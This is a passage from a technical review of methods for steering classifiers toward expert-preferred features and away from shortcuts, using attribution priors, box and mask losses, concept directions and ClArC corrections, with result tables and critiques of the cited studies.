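Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two networks, ViT and DeiT, on difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) and on artworks and other renditions of objects (ImageNet-R):

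| Fine-tuning | ViT, photographs | ViT, renditions | DeiT, photographs | DeiT, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 33.8 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| Both directions | 24.1 | 36.3 | 17.2 | 32.4 |
| Discouraging only | 24.1 | 34.3 | 17.9 | 32.6 |
| Encouraging only | 19.1 | 35.9 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

Discouragement produced nearly all of the gain on photographs. Encouragement added two percentage points for ViT on renditions but nothing for DeiT. The comparison is unequal because the encouraging term had a much smaller weight. Discouragement also lowered ViT's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, which fell from 81.5% to 80.3% with both terms but stayed at 81.5% with encouragement alone.

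A later method encourages particular parts of an object instead of the whole object. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to propose concepts such as "long beak" and "wings", and another model to find them in each image. The loss is −log Φ for image patches that contain a concept and −log(1 − Φ) for the rest, where Φ is the patch's relevance between 0 and 1. Neither term can fall below zero, so the reward is limited. The loss also raises the relevance of neglected concepts more strongly than a squared distance would. At Φ = 0.01, the slope of −log Φ has a magnitude of 100, compared with about 2 for (1 − Φ)².

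Elisha and colleagues also removed each term in turn. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 24.11% with both terms, 24.10% without encouragement and 19.14% without discouragement. These figures match those of Chefer and colleagues to within a tenth of a point, even though the masks and losses differ. Elisha and colleagues do not explain the match, and their other tables give 26.05% and 27.76% for the full method with the same network and test set. The results are therefore weak evidence that encouragement adds nothing.

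Both methods divide an image into parts to encourage and parts to discourage. Their experiments do not test whether training can encourage a feature that no region contains, such as the asymmetry of a mole, while discouraging another and leaving other features alone. The publication list on Friedrich Schiller University Jena's page *Jan Blunk, M.Sc* has no later paper on the two-sided loss, but it mentions a 2024 master's thesis on feature steering through multi-task learning.

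AMSEL, a method described in a 2025 paper, takes a different approach to partial reliance on a shortcut. It keeps a trained network's hidden layers and trains several final layers on data in which the shortcut ranges from its original strength to none. It then estimates how strongly the shortcut predicts the label in the new data and selects the most suitable final layer. The developer does not have to decide during training how much the network should rely on the shortcut, but the method only adjusts known shortcuts and does not encourage features that experts prefer.

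## Raising relevance with expert annotations and priors

The two-sided loss requires a list of features to encourage, and a loss with targets also requires a target value for each one. Experts can rarely supply either. A geneticist may know which genes work together, but not what attribution each should have in a model of drug response. A radiologist can draw a box around a shadow on a lung, but cannot say how much each pixel in it should count. Researchers have therefore designed losses that use this kind of knowledge directly.

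### Relations between features

Erion and colleagues call any differentiable penalty on a model's attributions an attribution prior. Their own penalties compare features with one another, so individual features don't need target attributions. They compute the attributions with expected gradients, which uses other training examples as baselines.

For images, they assume that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally. If a(i, j) is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty is:

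Σ |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)| + |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)|

Erion and colleagues penalize the sum of absolute differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with attributions 0, 1, 0, 1 adds 3 to this sum, while 0, 1, 1, 0 adds 2. A network could also lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions, so they first divide the attributions by their standard deviation.

They tested the smoothness penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random noise added to the test images. At high noise levels, the network trained with the penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point and made the network modestly more robust. On the much larger ImageNet, fine-tuning with the penalty lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%,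 and a stronger penalty lowered it to 67.4%. The penalty contains no information about which part of an image should matter, so it is a weak form of expert knowledge.

The penalty for genes is more specific. It uses a database of gene interactions, in which Wij is the strength of the link between genes i and j:

Σ Wij · (ai − aj)²

Here ai is the average size of gene i's attributions over all patients. In the model with two copies of the same information, ai is proportional to the size of the weight wi. If the database links the copies, (0.5, 0.5) is the only pair of weights that predicts perfectly and has no penalty, so the penalty determines the weights without anyone choosing between the copies. This pair is also the safest if either input may fail.

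Erion and colleagues trained a network to predict how the cancer cells of 218 leukaemia patients would respond to 145 drugs, and tested it on patients left out of training. After ordinary training, they trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between the prediction loss and the penalty. The steered network explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the ordinary one (p = 0.002 over ten training runs each). Three controls gave no significant gain: a random graph with the same number of links, the same extra training without the penalty, and the same penalty applied to input gradients. The gain therefore depended on both the biological knowledge in the graph and a suitable choice of attribution.

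The steered network's most important genes also matched more than 150 known groups of related genes, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is partly a direct effect of the penalty, which spreads relevance across linked genes, whereas an ordinary network may use one gene from each group and ignore the rest. In the 2021 journal version, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels also report that the steered network's top-ranked genes included more of the genes that a separate database associates with the disease.

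For health records, the aim is the opposite: to concentrate relevance on a few features, for instance because each laboratory test costs money. The standard way to do this is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights. But this sum is w for a model that puts a weight of w on one feature, and only w/2 for a model that puts w/(2p) on each of p features. Erion and colleagues instead maximise the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality:

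G = Σi Σj |ai − aj| / (2p · Σi ai)

With two features, G is 0 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and 0.5 for (1, 0) or (0, 1). It is only 0.0025 for (−99, 100), so this reward does not encourage weights to grow without limit. Because (1, 0) and (0, 1) score the same, the reward makes a model rely on one of two copies of a feature, but which one is left to chance.

The test data came from a health survey that recorded 35 measurements, such as age and blood values, for 13,000 people. The task was to predict who would be alive ten years later. Networks trained on only 100 people, with another 100 for tuning, were more accurate and sparser with the Gini reward than with the established penalties. The result held over 200 random draws of the training data.

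### Learning importance from descriptions

Sometimes experts can describe features without knowing how the descriptions relate to importance. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, train a second model to learn this relation. The first model, f, predicts the label from the features as usual. The second, g, receives only a description of each feature and predicts how important the feature should be:

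average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · Σx ‖a(x) − g(M)‖₁

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, a(x) contains the attributions for example x, and each row of M describes one feature. Training alternates between updating the prediction model f and updating g. The attributions of f therefore move towards the importances that g predicts, while g's predictions move towards the attributions of f.

g cannot copy everything f does, because it is a tiny network whose only input is a few facts about each feature. It must predict the same importance for any two genes with the same description. Evidence that one kind of gene is useful therefore raises the target for all genes of that kind, including those whose data alone are too noisy to show their usefulness.

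Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks. One was to predict the level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 tissue samples. The other was to predict how the cells of 217 leukaemia patients respond to the drug dasatinib. The descriptions included whether a gene is known to regulate others and how strongly it is connected to other genes. The table gives the mean squared error on test data:

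| Training | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Second model with random descriptions | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Second model with real descriptions | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The real descriptions gave the lowest error on both tasks, while feeding the same facts into the network as ordinary inputs increased the error. Each figure is an average over five splits of the data, and the lead over the L1 penalty is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard errors, which are about 0.13 and 0.07.

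Researchers can also inspect the second model. For the leukaemia task, it had learned to give more importance to genes whose activity more closely tracked that of many other genes, which agrees with earlier research on cancer. The method assumes that a feature is about equally important in every example. Weinberger and colleagues consider this reasonable for some tables of medical data but not for images, where an object can appear anywhere.

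A language model could supply this kind of knowledge for small tables by rating each variable's importance from its name. Weinberger and colleagues did not test this, but their method could use such ratings in two ways. The ratings could form one column of M, and the second model could then learn to ignore them if they were poor; random descriptions did little harm in the experiments above. The ratings could instead replace g(M) as fixed targets, but then training would not correct them.

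Fixed ratings can make predictions worse even when each rating is sensible on its own. Suppose a language model rates both copies in the two-copy example as fully important and gives each a target weight of 1. With a squared penalty on each weight's distance from its target and λ = 1, the best weights are 2/3 each, so every prediction is a third too large. Someone who rates the features one at a time cannot know that they carry the same information. A second model would avoid this by learning a target of 0.5 for each copy.

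### Boxes around the evidence

In photographs, the usual form of expert knowledge is a box around the object. Training can use the box to penalise attribution outside it, to reward attribution inside it, or both. Rao and colleagues compared four losses that make different choices:

- **Outside only** adds up the squared attributions outside the box. It generalises the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced for input gradients.
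- **Inside only** averages −log a over the box, where a is the attribution divided by the largest one in the image. It ignores everything outside.
- **Uniform** averages the distance of each attribution from a target, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside.
- **Share** is the Energy loss from the previous section, the negative of the share of positive attribution that lies inside the box.

A tiny example shows how they differ. An image has four cells, the box covers two of them, and the object fills only one of those two. Lower scores are better:

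| Attributions | Outside only | Inside only | Uniform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object: 1 and 0.1 inside, 0 and 0 outside | 0 | 1.15 | 0.23 | −1 |
| Filling the box: 1 and 1 inside, 0 and 0 outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaking out: 1 and 1 inside, 1 and 0 outside | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.67 |

The inside-only loss does not detect the leak. Both it and the uniform loss push the network to use the background inside the box, and the uniform loss scores the map on the object almost as badly as the leaking map. The share loss accepts both maps that stay in the box.

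On the two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, the share loss scored highest on the share it optimises, while the uniform loss scored highest on overlap between attributions and boxes. Each loss therefore did best on the measure closest to its own formula. A fairer comparison used the exact object outlines available for some VOC test images. Within the boxes, networks trained with the share loss placed more of their attribution on the object itself than networks trained with the uniform loss did.

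This difference matters when boxes are inaccurate. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the share loss hardly changed. Results with the uniform loss became much worse, because that loss rewarded the network for filling the extra space. The share loss also worked with few boxes. With boxes on 25 VOC images, or 1% of the training set, the share inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by only 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

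The attribution method had a large effect when training guided attributions for single pixels. The best results came from B-cos networks, whose design allows exact calculation of each pixel's contribution to a prediction. One of these networks reached a share of 71.7% with an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the ordinary network with the best share.

Guiding the last layer, where attributions are coarse, worked for every type of network. It also takes less compute, because attributions do not have to be calculated back through the whole network. In B-cos networks, guiding a middle layer improved the pixel-level attributions almost as much as guiding the pixels directly, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

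Guidance usually lowered the F1 score slightly, although some networks gained up to 1.4 points. A drop is not surprising on these collections, because the test photographs show objects in the same surroundings as the training photographs, so a network that does not use the road when detecting cars loses useful evidence. The bird photographs described earlier are a better test because they break the link between bird and background. On waterbirds photographed on land, the uniform loss gained about 8 percentage points and the share loss about 13.

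### Boxes and outlines in medical images

Several studies from 2026 apply these ideas to VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. These boxes are usually much larger than the abnormality, so they contain a lot of healthy tissue.

Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, train networks from a handful of examples per diagnosis. The network compares a new image with the average of the examples of each diagnosis in one of its hidden layers. The steering term compares the Grad-CAM heatmap G, which marks the regions that support the diagnosis, with the expert's mask M:

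1 − 2·|G ∩ M| / (|G| + |M|)

This Dice loss penalises attribution outside the region and rewards attribution inside it. In the four-cell example, its usual form for graded maps gives a loss of 0.29 for the map on the object and 0.20 for the leaking map, so minimising it favours a heatmap that fills the box and spills over. This is less of a problem for the study's brain scans, where the tumours are outlined, than for X-rays annotated with boxes.

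Accuracy was 92% on the brain scans, 76% on VinDr-CXR and 62% on X-rays of COVID-19 patients, each higher than without guidance. Wang and colleagues also choose training images by how uncertain the network is and how far its heatmap lies from the expert's region. With 680 images chosen this way, accuracy was 76%, compared with 57% for a random choice. The method requires the expert's region before it can choose an image, so it reduces the number of training images but not the annotation work.

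In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (May 2026), Faruqui and Dubey compared seven designs of the steering term on seven diseases, training a separate network for each combination of disease, design and steering weight. Every design keeps the strongest half of the heatmap and penalises the fraction of that half that lies outside the boxes. The designs differ in the score from which Grad-CAM computes the heatmap. One uses the network's output for the disease, z1. Three use the difference z1 − z0 between the outputs for diseased and healthy, either unchanged, as an absolute value or squared. The other three use the difference between the two probabilities in the same three forms.

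The squared difference between outputs reportedly gave the most reliable heatmaps, and z1 alone gave the worst. A plausible explanation is that a heatmap for z1 also shows features that raise both outputs equally and so do not change the prediction.

The ranking of the other six is harder to accept. All of them are functions of z1 − z0, so their gradients differ only by a factor that is constant across the image. The method rescales every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which removes any positive factor. So whenever the network predicts the disease, the six designs give the same heatmap and loss, apart from rounding errors. Much of the reported difference may be chance, since each combination had only one network.

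The main conclusion is that the steering weight controls a trade-off. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, more of the total attribution fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps touched fewer boxes. Median accuracy stayed about the same, although results varied more between diseases. The fraction of the strongest half that lay inside the boxes also fell. A larger weight should have raised it, because the steering term is exactly 1 minus that fraction. The printed formula may not match the code, since it turns the heatmap into ones and zeros, which would leave gradient descent with no usable gradient. The trade-off therefore needs confirmation.

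Their October study, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), keeps the heatmap's values and trains one network to detect all 14 abnormalities. An X-ray can show several at once, so a loss that pooled all the boxes could reward a network for detecting an enlarged heart by looking at a scar on the lung. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate heatmap for each abnormality present and compare it only with that abnormality's boxes. They set values below half the maximum to zero, and the loss is the share of what remains that falls outside the boxes. They average the loss within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common findings do not dominate.

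Apart from the threshold, this loss and the share loss steer a network in the same way, because 1 minus a share and the negative of a share have the same slope. Faruqui and Dubey nevertheless describe the first as a penalty on evidence outside the boxes, while Rao and colleagues describe the share loss as also raising evidence inside them.

They used 12,000 X-rays for training and 1,500 for testing. The table gives the share of all attribution inside the right boxes, including the weak values that the loss ignores, and the F1 score over all abnormalities:

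| Network | Share, λ = 0 | Share, λ = 0.1 | Share, λ = 1 | F1, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Even a small steering weight moved most of the attribution that training could move, and prediction quality changed little. The changes in F1 are hard to interpret because Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once. They also did not train a version with pooled boxes, so the results do not show how much the separate boxes contributed. A later section discusses whether a larger share means a network uses better evidence.

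Because of the threshold, the loss can be zero when most of the attribution is outside the box. This happens, for example, when one cell inside the box has a value of 1 and nine cells outside have a value of 0.4, which puts only 22% of the attribution inside. The method worked worst for abnormalities whose boxes were much smaller than one cell of the heatmap.

The loss skips any abnormality that has no box in an image, so a missing annotation usually does no harm. But if a radiologist marks only one of two similar shadows, the loss penalizes the network for using evidence from the other. Oversized boxes are therefore safer than missing ones for losses based on a share. VinDr-CXR reduces this risk by having several radiologists read the images, and Faruqui and Dubey combine all the radiologists' boxes.

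### Learning the masks instead of drawing them

Boxes and outlines take time to draw, so some researchers generate them automatically. Hong, Chen and colleagues argue in *From Attribution to Action* (2026) that general-purpose tools are not good enough for this. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), for example, divides any photograph into regions, but it has no information about the task, so it may pick out the grass around a dog instead of the dog.

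Their method, ALIGN, trains a small second network to draw a mask M for each image, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Let p(·) be the classifier's probability for the right class. The mask network lowers this loss:

(1 − [p(x·M) − p(x·(1 − M))])² + λ1 · size of M + λ2 · roughness of M

The first term is small if the classifier recognises the object from the part of the image inside the mask but not from the rest. The other terms keep the mask small and smooth. After each update of the mask network, ALIGN updates the classifier to predict well and to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to the mask. A cross-entropy loss between the heatmap and the mask rewards attribution inside the mask and penalises it outside.

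Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on two collections of natural images, each with four parts that differ in source or location. They also replaced the learned masks with masks from SAM and with each pixel's brightness. Averaged over the four parts of each collection, accuracy in per cent was:

| Masks used for guidance | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 78.7 |
| SAM | 85.7 | 78.6 |
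| Brightness | 86.4 | 78.4 |
| Learned | 87.4 | 81.0 |

On average, guidance from SAM and from brightness both lowered accuracy compared with no guidance, although the paper's text says they improved it. On VLCS, SAM's masks lowered accuracy on all four parts and did worse on average than brightness, which contains no information about where the object is. Poor masks can therefore be worse than no masks. The learned masks raised average accuracy on both collections.

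In a harder test, Hong and colleagues trained on one part of VLCS and tested on another. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other 4. On average it gained 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training.

Unlike the other methods here, ALIGN uses no expert knowledge in training. Its mask network learns from the classifier which regions make the classifier confident. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, the mask with the lowest loss covers the water, and the next update makes the classifier rely on the water even more. The limits on the mask's size and smoothness do not prevent this, because water can also form a compact region. ALIGN can therefore sharpen a network's focus on features it already uses, but correcting a shortcut still requires an expert's annotation or training images in which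 the shortcut fails.

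## Steering concepts in the hidden layers

Boxes and masks cannot mark features that have no fixed place in an image, such as the texture of an animal's coat or the age of a face. To steer such features, developers look for them in the network's hidden layers.

### Finding a concept direction

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Been Kim and colleagues published a way to find this direction in 2018. It takes three steps, as Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Concept Removal*:

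1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped patterns, and random images that do not.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction v.

The network's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which its output f changes when the activations a move along v:

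S(x) = ∇f(a) · v

For example, suppose the output rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and by 1 per unit of the second. If v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This sensitivity is an input gradient taken at a hidden layer, so it too is near zero where the output is flat, even if the network relies on the concept.

Kim and colleagues summarise the result for each class as a TCAV score, the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. Their tests showed that stripes matter for recognising zebras but not horses. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network should score about 0.5 for a concept it does not use, because small random effects are positive half the time.

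The direction that best separates activations with a concept from those without it can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves them. Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 = t + n and a2 = n, where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. The classifier can cancel the noise by computing a1 − a2, so it finds the direction (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes only a1, which moves the activations along (1, 0). If the network's output is a1 + a2, its sensitivity along (1, −1) is already zero, so penalizing that sensitivity has no effect, even though adding the concept raises the output by 1.

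Dreyer and colleagues therefore use the covariance between the activations and the concept label:

v = Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

The bars stand for averages. In the example, this gives a multiple of (1, 0), as it should. The formula also works if t is a graded rating, such as a dermatologist's score for asymmetry, although the experiments use only yes-or-no labels.

To check the estimates, they added artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. On three data sets, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, while the directions from four kinds of linear classifier stayed below 0.6. The covariance direction can also be wrong. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) estimated a direction for the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs. In one network, the estimate from existing photographs had a similarity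 of −0.08 with the true change. Pasting patches onto clean photographs and comparing the pairs raised it to 0.45.

### Concept Distillation

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, use concept directions to fine-tune a trained network. To make it less sensitive to a concept, they add this term to the prediction loss L:

λ · |cos(∇L, v)|

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden activations. When the goal is to make the network more sensitive, the term becomes λ · (1 − |cos(∇L, v)|).

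Both versions lie between 0 and λ, so the reward for sensitising is bounded, unlike the rewards discussed earlier. But a cosine ignores the gradient's length. If v = (1, 0), gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 10) both give a sensitivity of 1 to the concept, but their cosines with v are 1 and about 0.1. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to everything else. A gradient of (0.01, 0) also earns the full reward for sensitising, even though the concept hardly affects the loss. The reward is highest when no other direction in the layer has any influence, and it is the same whether the concept counts for or against a class.

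Gupta and colleagues add two refinements. The first replaces the prediction loss inside the cosine with a loss defined at the hidden layer. They group each class's activations into seven clusters and take the average squared distance from an example to the cluster centres Pk:

(1/K) · Σk ‖a − Pk‖²

The gradient of this formula at the same layer is 2(a − P̄), where P̄ is the average of the centres. The loss as printed therefore discourages images of one class from differing along the concept direction and does not measure how later layers use the concept.

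The second refinement uses a teacher network, because a biased network may have no clean direction for a concept. In a network trained on digits that each had their own colour, for example, the direction for "red" had a similarity of −0.02 with red patches. Gupta and colleagues therefore find the direction in DINO, a large network trained on many unlabelled images. A small encoder, trained on 50 to 150 concept images, maps DINO's activations to those of the smaller network. The mapped direction had a similarity of 0.29 with red patches but only −0.04 with red zeros, so it represented red patches better than red digits.

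They tested the method on three sets of digits with a shortcut: a colour for each digit, a grey patch, or a texture for each digit. The test images broke the link. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Training | Colour | Grey patch | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52.8 | 11.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.1 | 99.0 | 11.4 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 97.2 | 10.2 |
| Concept loss without teacher | 27.0 | 87.5 | 38.7 |
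| Concept loss with teacher | 41.8 | 98.6 | 48.8 |
| Concept loss with teacher and input-gradient penalty | 50.9 | 99.0 | 56.6 |

The concept loss gave no advantage for the grey patch, which occupies its own pixels. It helped most with texture, where the older penalties did no better than guessing. Those penalties were a weak baseline for texture because they acted on single pixels, and a single pixel cannot show a texture.

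The teacher must have learned the concept but not the bias. When Gupta and colleagues used small teachers trained on coloured digits, the student's accuracy fell from 40.5% with a 5% biased teacher to 23.2% with a 90% biased one, below the 27.0% it reached with no teacher. The student reached only 23.6% with a teacher trained on ordinary grey digits, because that teacher's training data contained no colour.

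A harder test trained a gender classifier on photographs of young women and old men, then tested it on old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%. A rival debiasing method reached 61.3%, but its results varied by more than the 1.7-point gap between the two methods. The TCAV score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13, which Gupta and colleagues count as a success. By Dreyer and colleagues' standard, the score should have ended near 0.5, and 0.13 suggests that age now pushed most predictions the other way, though perhaps only slightly.

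The last experiment used a network that splits a photograph into the colour of its surfaces and the light falling on them. Making the predicted surface colours insensitive to lighting reduced their mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.052, whereas training the same network for longer without the concept loss raised the error to 0.080.

All these experiments reduce a network's sensitivity to a concept. Gupta and colleagues describe the last one as adding prior knowledge, but it also works by making an output ignore a concept. They give a loss for increasing sensitivity but never test it, so the paper provides no evidence that training can make a network rely more on a concept such as asymmetry.

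### The ClArC family

A group of correction methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) also uses concept directions. Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced the first two in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). They preferred to change the activations directly because penalizing explanations might alter the explanations without correcting the network.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artefact's component from every input as the network runs:

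a′ = a − (v · (a − z)) · v

Here v has length 1 and z is the average activation of examples without the artefact. Every input then has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use v to tell inputs apart. This method needs little or no further training. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the artefact's component to examples of all classes during fine-tuning, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class.

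Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity:

λ · (∇(m · f(a)) · v)²

The vector m selects the classes to correct. This helps when an artefact for one class is legitimate evidence for another. In one test, a timestamp was a shortcut for recognising tench, a kind of fish, but related features helped to recognise digital clocks. Penalising only the tench output preserved accuracy on classes like digital clocks, while P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered it.

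To correct every class, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry of m to 1 or −1 at random for each example. If every entry were 1, an artefact that raised one class's output by 1 and lowered another's by 1 would give a penalty of zero. With random signs, the average penalty is the sum of the squared sensitivities, so opposite effects no longer cancel.

RR-ClArC keeps all layers up to the chosen one fixed, because otherwise the concept could move away from v. Gupta and colleagues observed something like this when they re-estimated their direction after 200 training steps. The concept loss roughly doubled but was still only about a fifth of its starting value.

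Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on four shortcuts. Three were artificial: extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, a hidden message in the pixel values of skin-lesion images, and the timestamp. The fourth was a natural link between collars and hair that is not blond. The table gives the accuracy of one network design, VGG-16, on images with the artefact, in per cent:

| Training | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
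|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

The input-gradient penalty did not reduce reliance on brightness, because a mask for brightness has to cover the whole image. RR-ClArC was best or tied for best in every column. It took about 20% longer than ordinary training, while the input-gradient penalty took 73% longer. RR-ClArC sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, by up to 5.5 percentage points with the other two network designs.

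### When directions overlap

All of these methods can damage features the expert wants to keep. Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 and a2. A ragged border of strength s adds s · (0.6, 0.8) to them, and a coloured patch of strength t adds t · (1, 0). These directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. If the output is 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2, it equals s + 0.6t, so the network uses both the border and the patch.

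P-ClArC removes the patch's influence by fixing a1 at its average for clean images, say 0. This leaves a2 = 0.8s and an output of 0.64s, so the border also loses 36% of its influence. If the threshold for melanoma is 1, a lesion with s = 1.2 and no patch now scores 0.77, and the network misses it.

A penalty on the gradient can avoid this loss, because training can adjust the later weights. The output 1.25·a2 equals s exactly and does not depend on the patch. But the correction becomes more sensitive to noise as the overlap grows. At a cosine of 0.95, the weight on a2 has to be 3.2, which multiplies any noise in a2 by the same factor. If the two directions coincide, no weights at this layer can separate them. Dreyer and colleagues also expect a large λ to reduce accuracy when the concept overlaps with useful directions.

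The choice of layer affects how much concepts overlap. Klochkov and colleagues penalise the length of the concept direction, which shrinks as the concept becomes harder to read from the layer. They trained networks on digits with stripes whose angle revealed the label, then tested them on plain digits. Applying the penalty at the last hidden layer gave accuracies of up to 98% in two networks but 84% in a third, whose layers narrowed more sharply. Adding the penalty at the third network's widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%. They tentatively suggest that narrow layers squeeze several concepts together.

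### Correcting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues found severe overlap in practice. They trained a network on pictures of computer-generated birds in two classes, after moving a third of the first class into the second and adding a green box to each moved picture. The direction for the green box also responded to pictures in the second class that had no box.

Their remedy, Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), applies the projection only when a condition holds. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the predicted class is one that the artefact favours, or if a small classifier detects the artefact in the activations, the later layers run again on corrected activations. An expert could also decide case by case. The method leaves the finished network's weights unchanged, so it is not feature steering in the sense used here, and the network still relies on the artefact whenever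 the condition does not hold.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one design, ResNet-18:

| Correction applied | Clean birds | Birds with green box | Clean skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8 | 12.1 | 83.3 |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| If the network predicts the linked class | 40.1 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| If the detector finds the artefact | 97.6 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| If both hold | 97.6 | 97.0 | 83.0 |

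Correcting every image ruined the predictions for clean birds. The class condition did not help, because it selected the same birds that the projection harmed, but the detector solved the problem.

However, R-ClArC avoids damage more reliably than it removes the shortcut. In the two other network designs, it preserved accuracy on clean birds, but no version improved accuracy on birds with the green box. When Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every skin-lesion image, ResNet-18 scored 50.1% without correction and 50.3% with both conditions, although the class condition alone gave 59.5%. The overlap also remains a problem for images that contain the artefact. In the two-activation example, R-ClArC would restore the border's full influence only for lesions without a patch.

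### A comparison with very few counterexamples

The original papers tested these methods on data sets of the developers' choosing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with other corrections on five image tasks:

- **Squares**: the brightness of a small square, with background brightness as the shortcut.
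- **Smiling**: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond**: whether a celebrity is blond, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17**: whether tissue contains cancer, with a hospital's colour cast as the shortcut.
- **Follicles**: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

The first four tasks had 800 training images and 200 validation images each. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut failed in 2% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric versions, it failed in 2% of the images in one class and carried no information in the other. Each rare group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

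The comparison included group DRO, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group, and CFKD adds altered images to the training set. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut when the methods received correct shortcut labels, which CFKD does not use.

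| Data set | None | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
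| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
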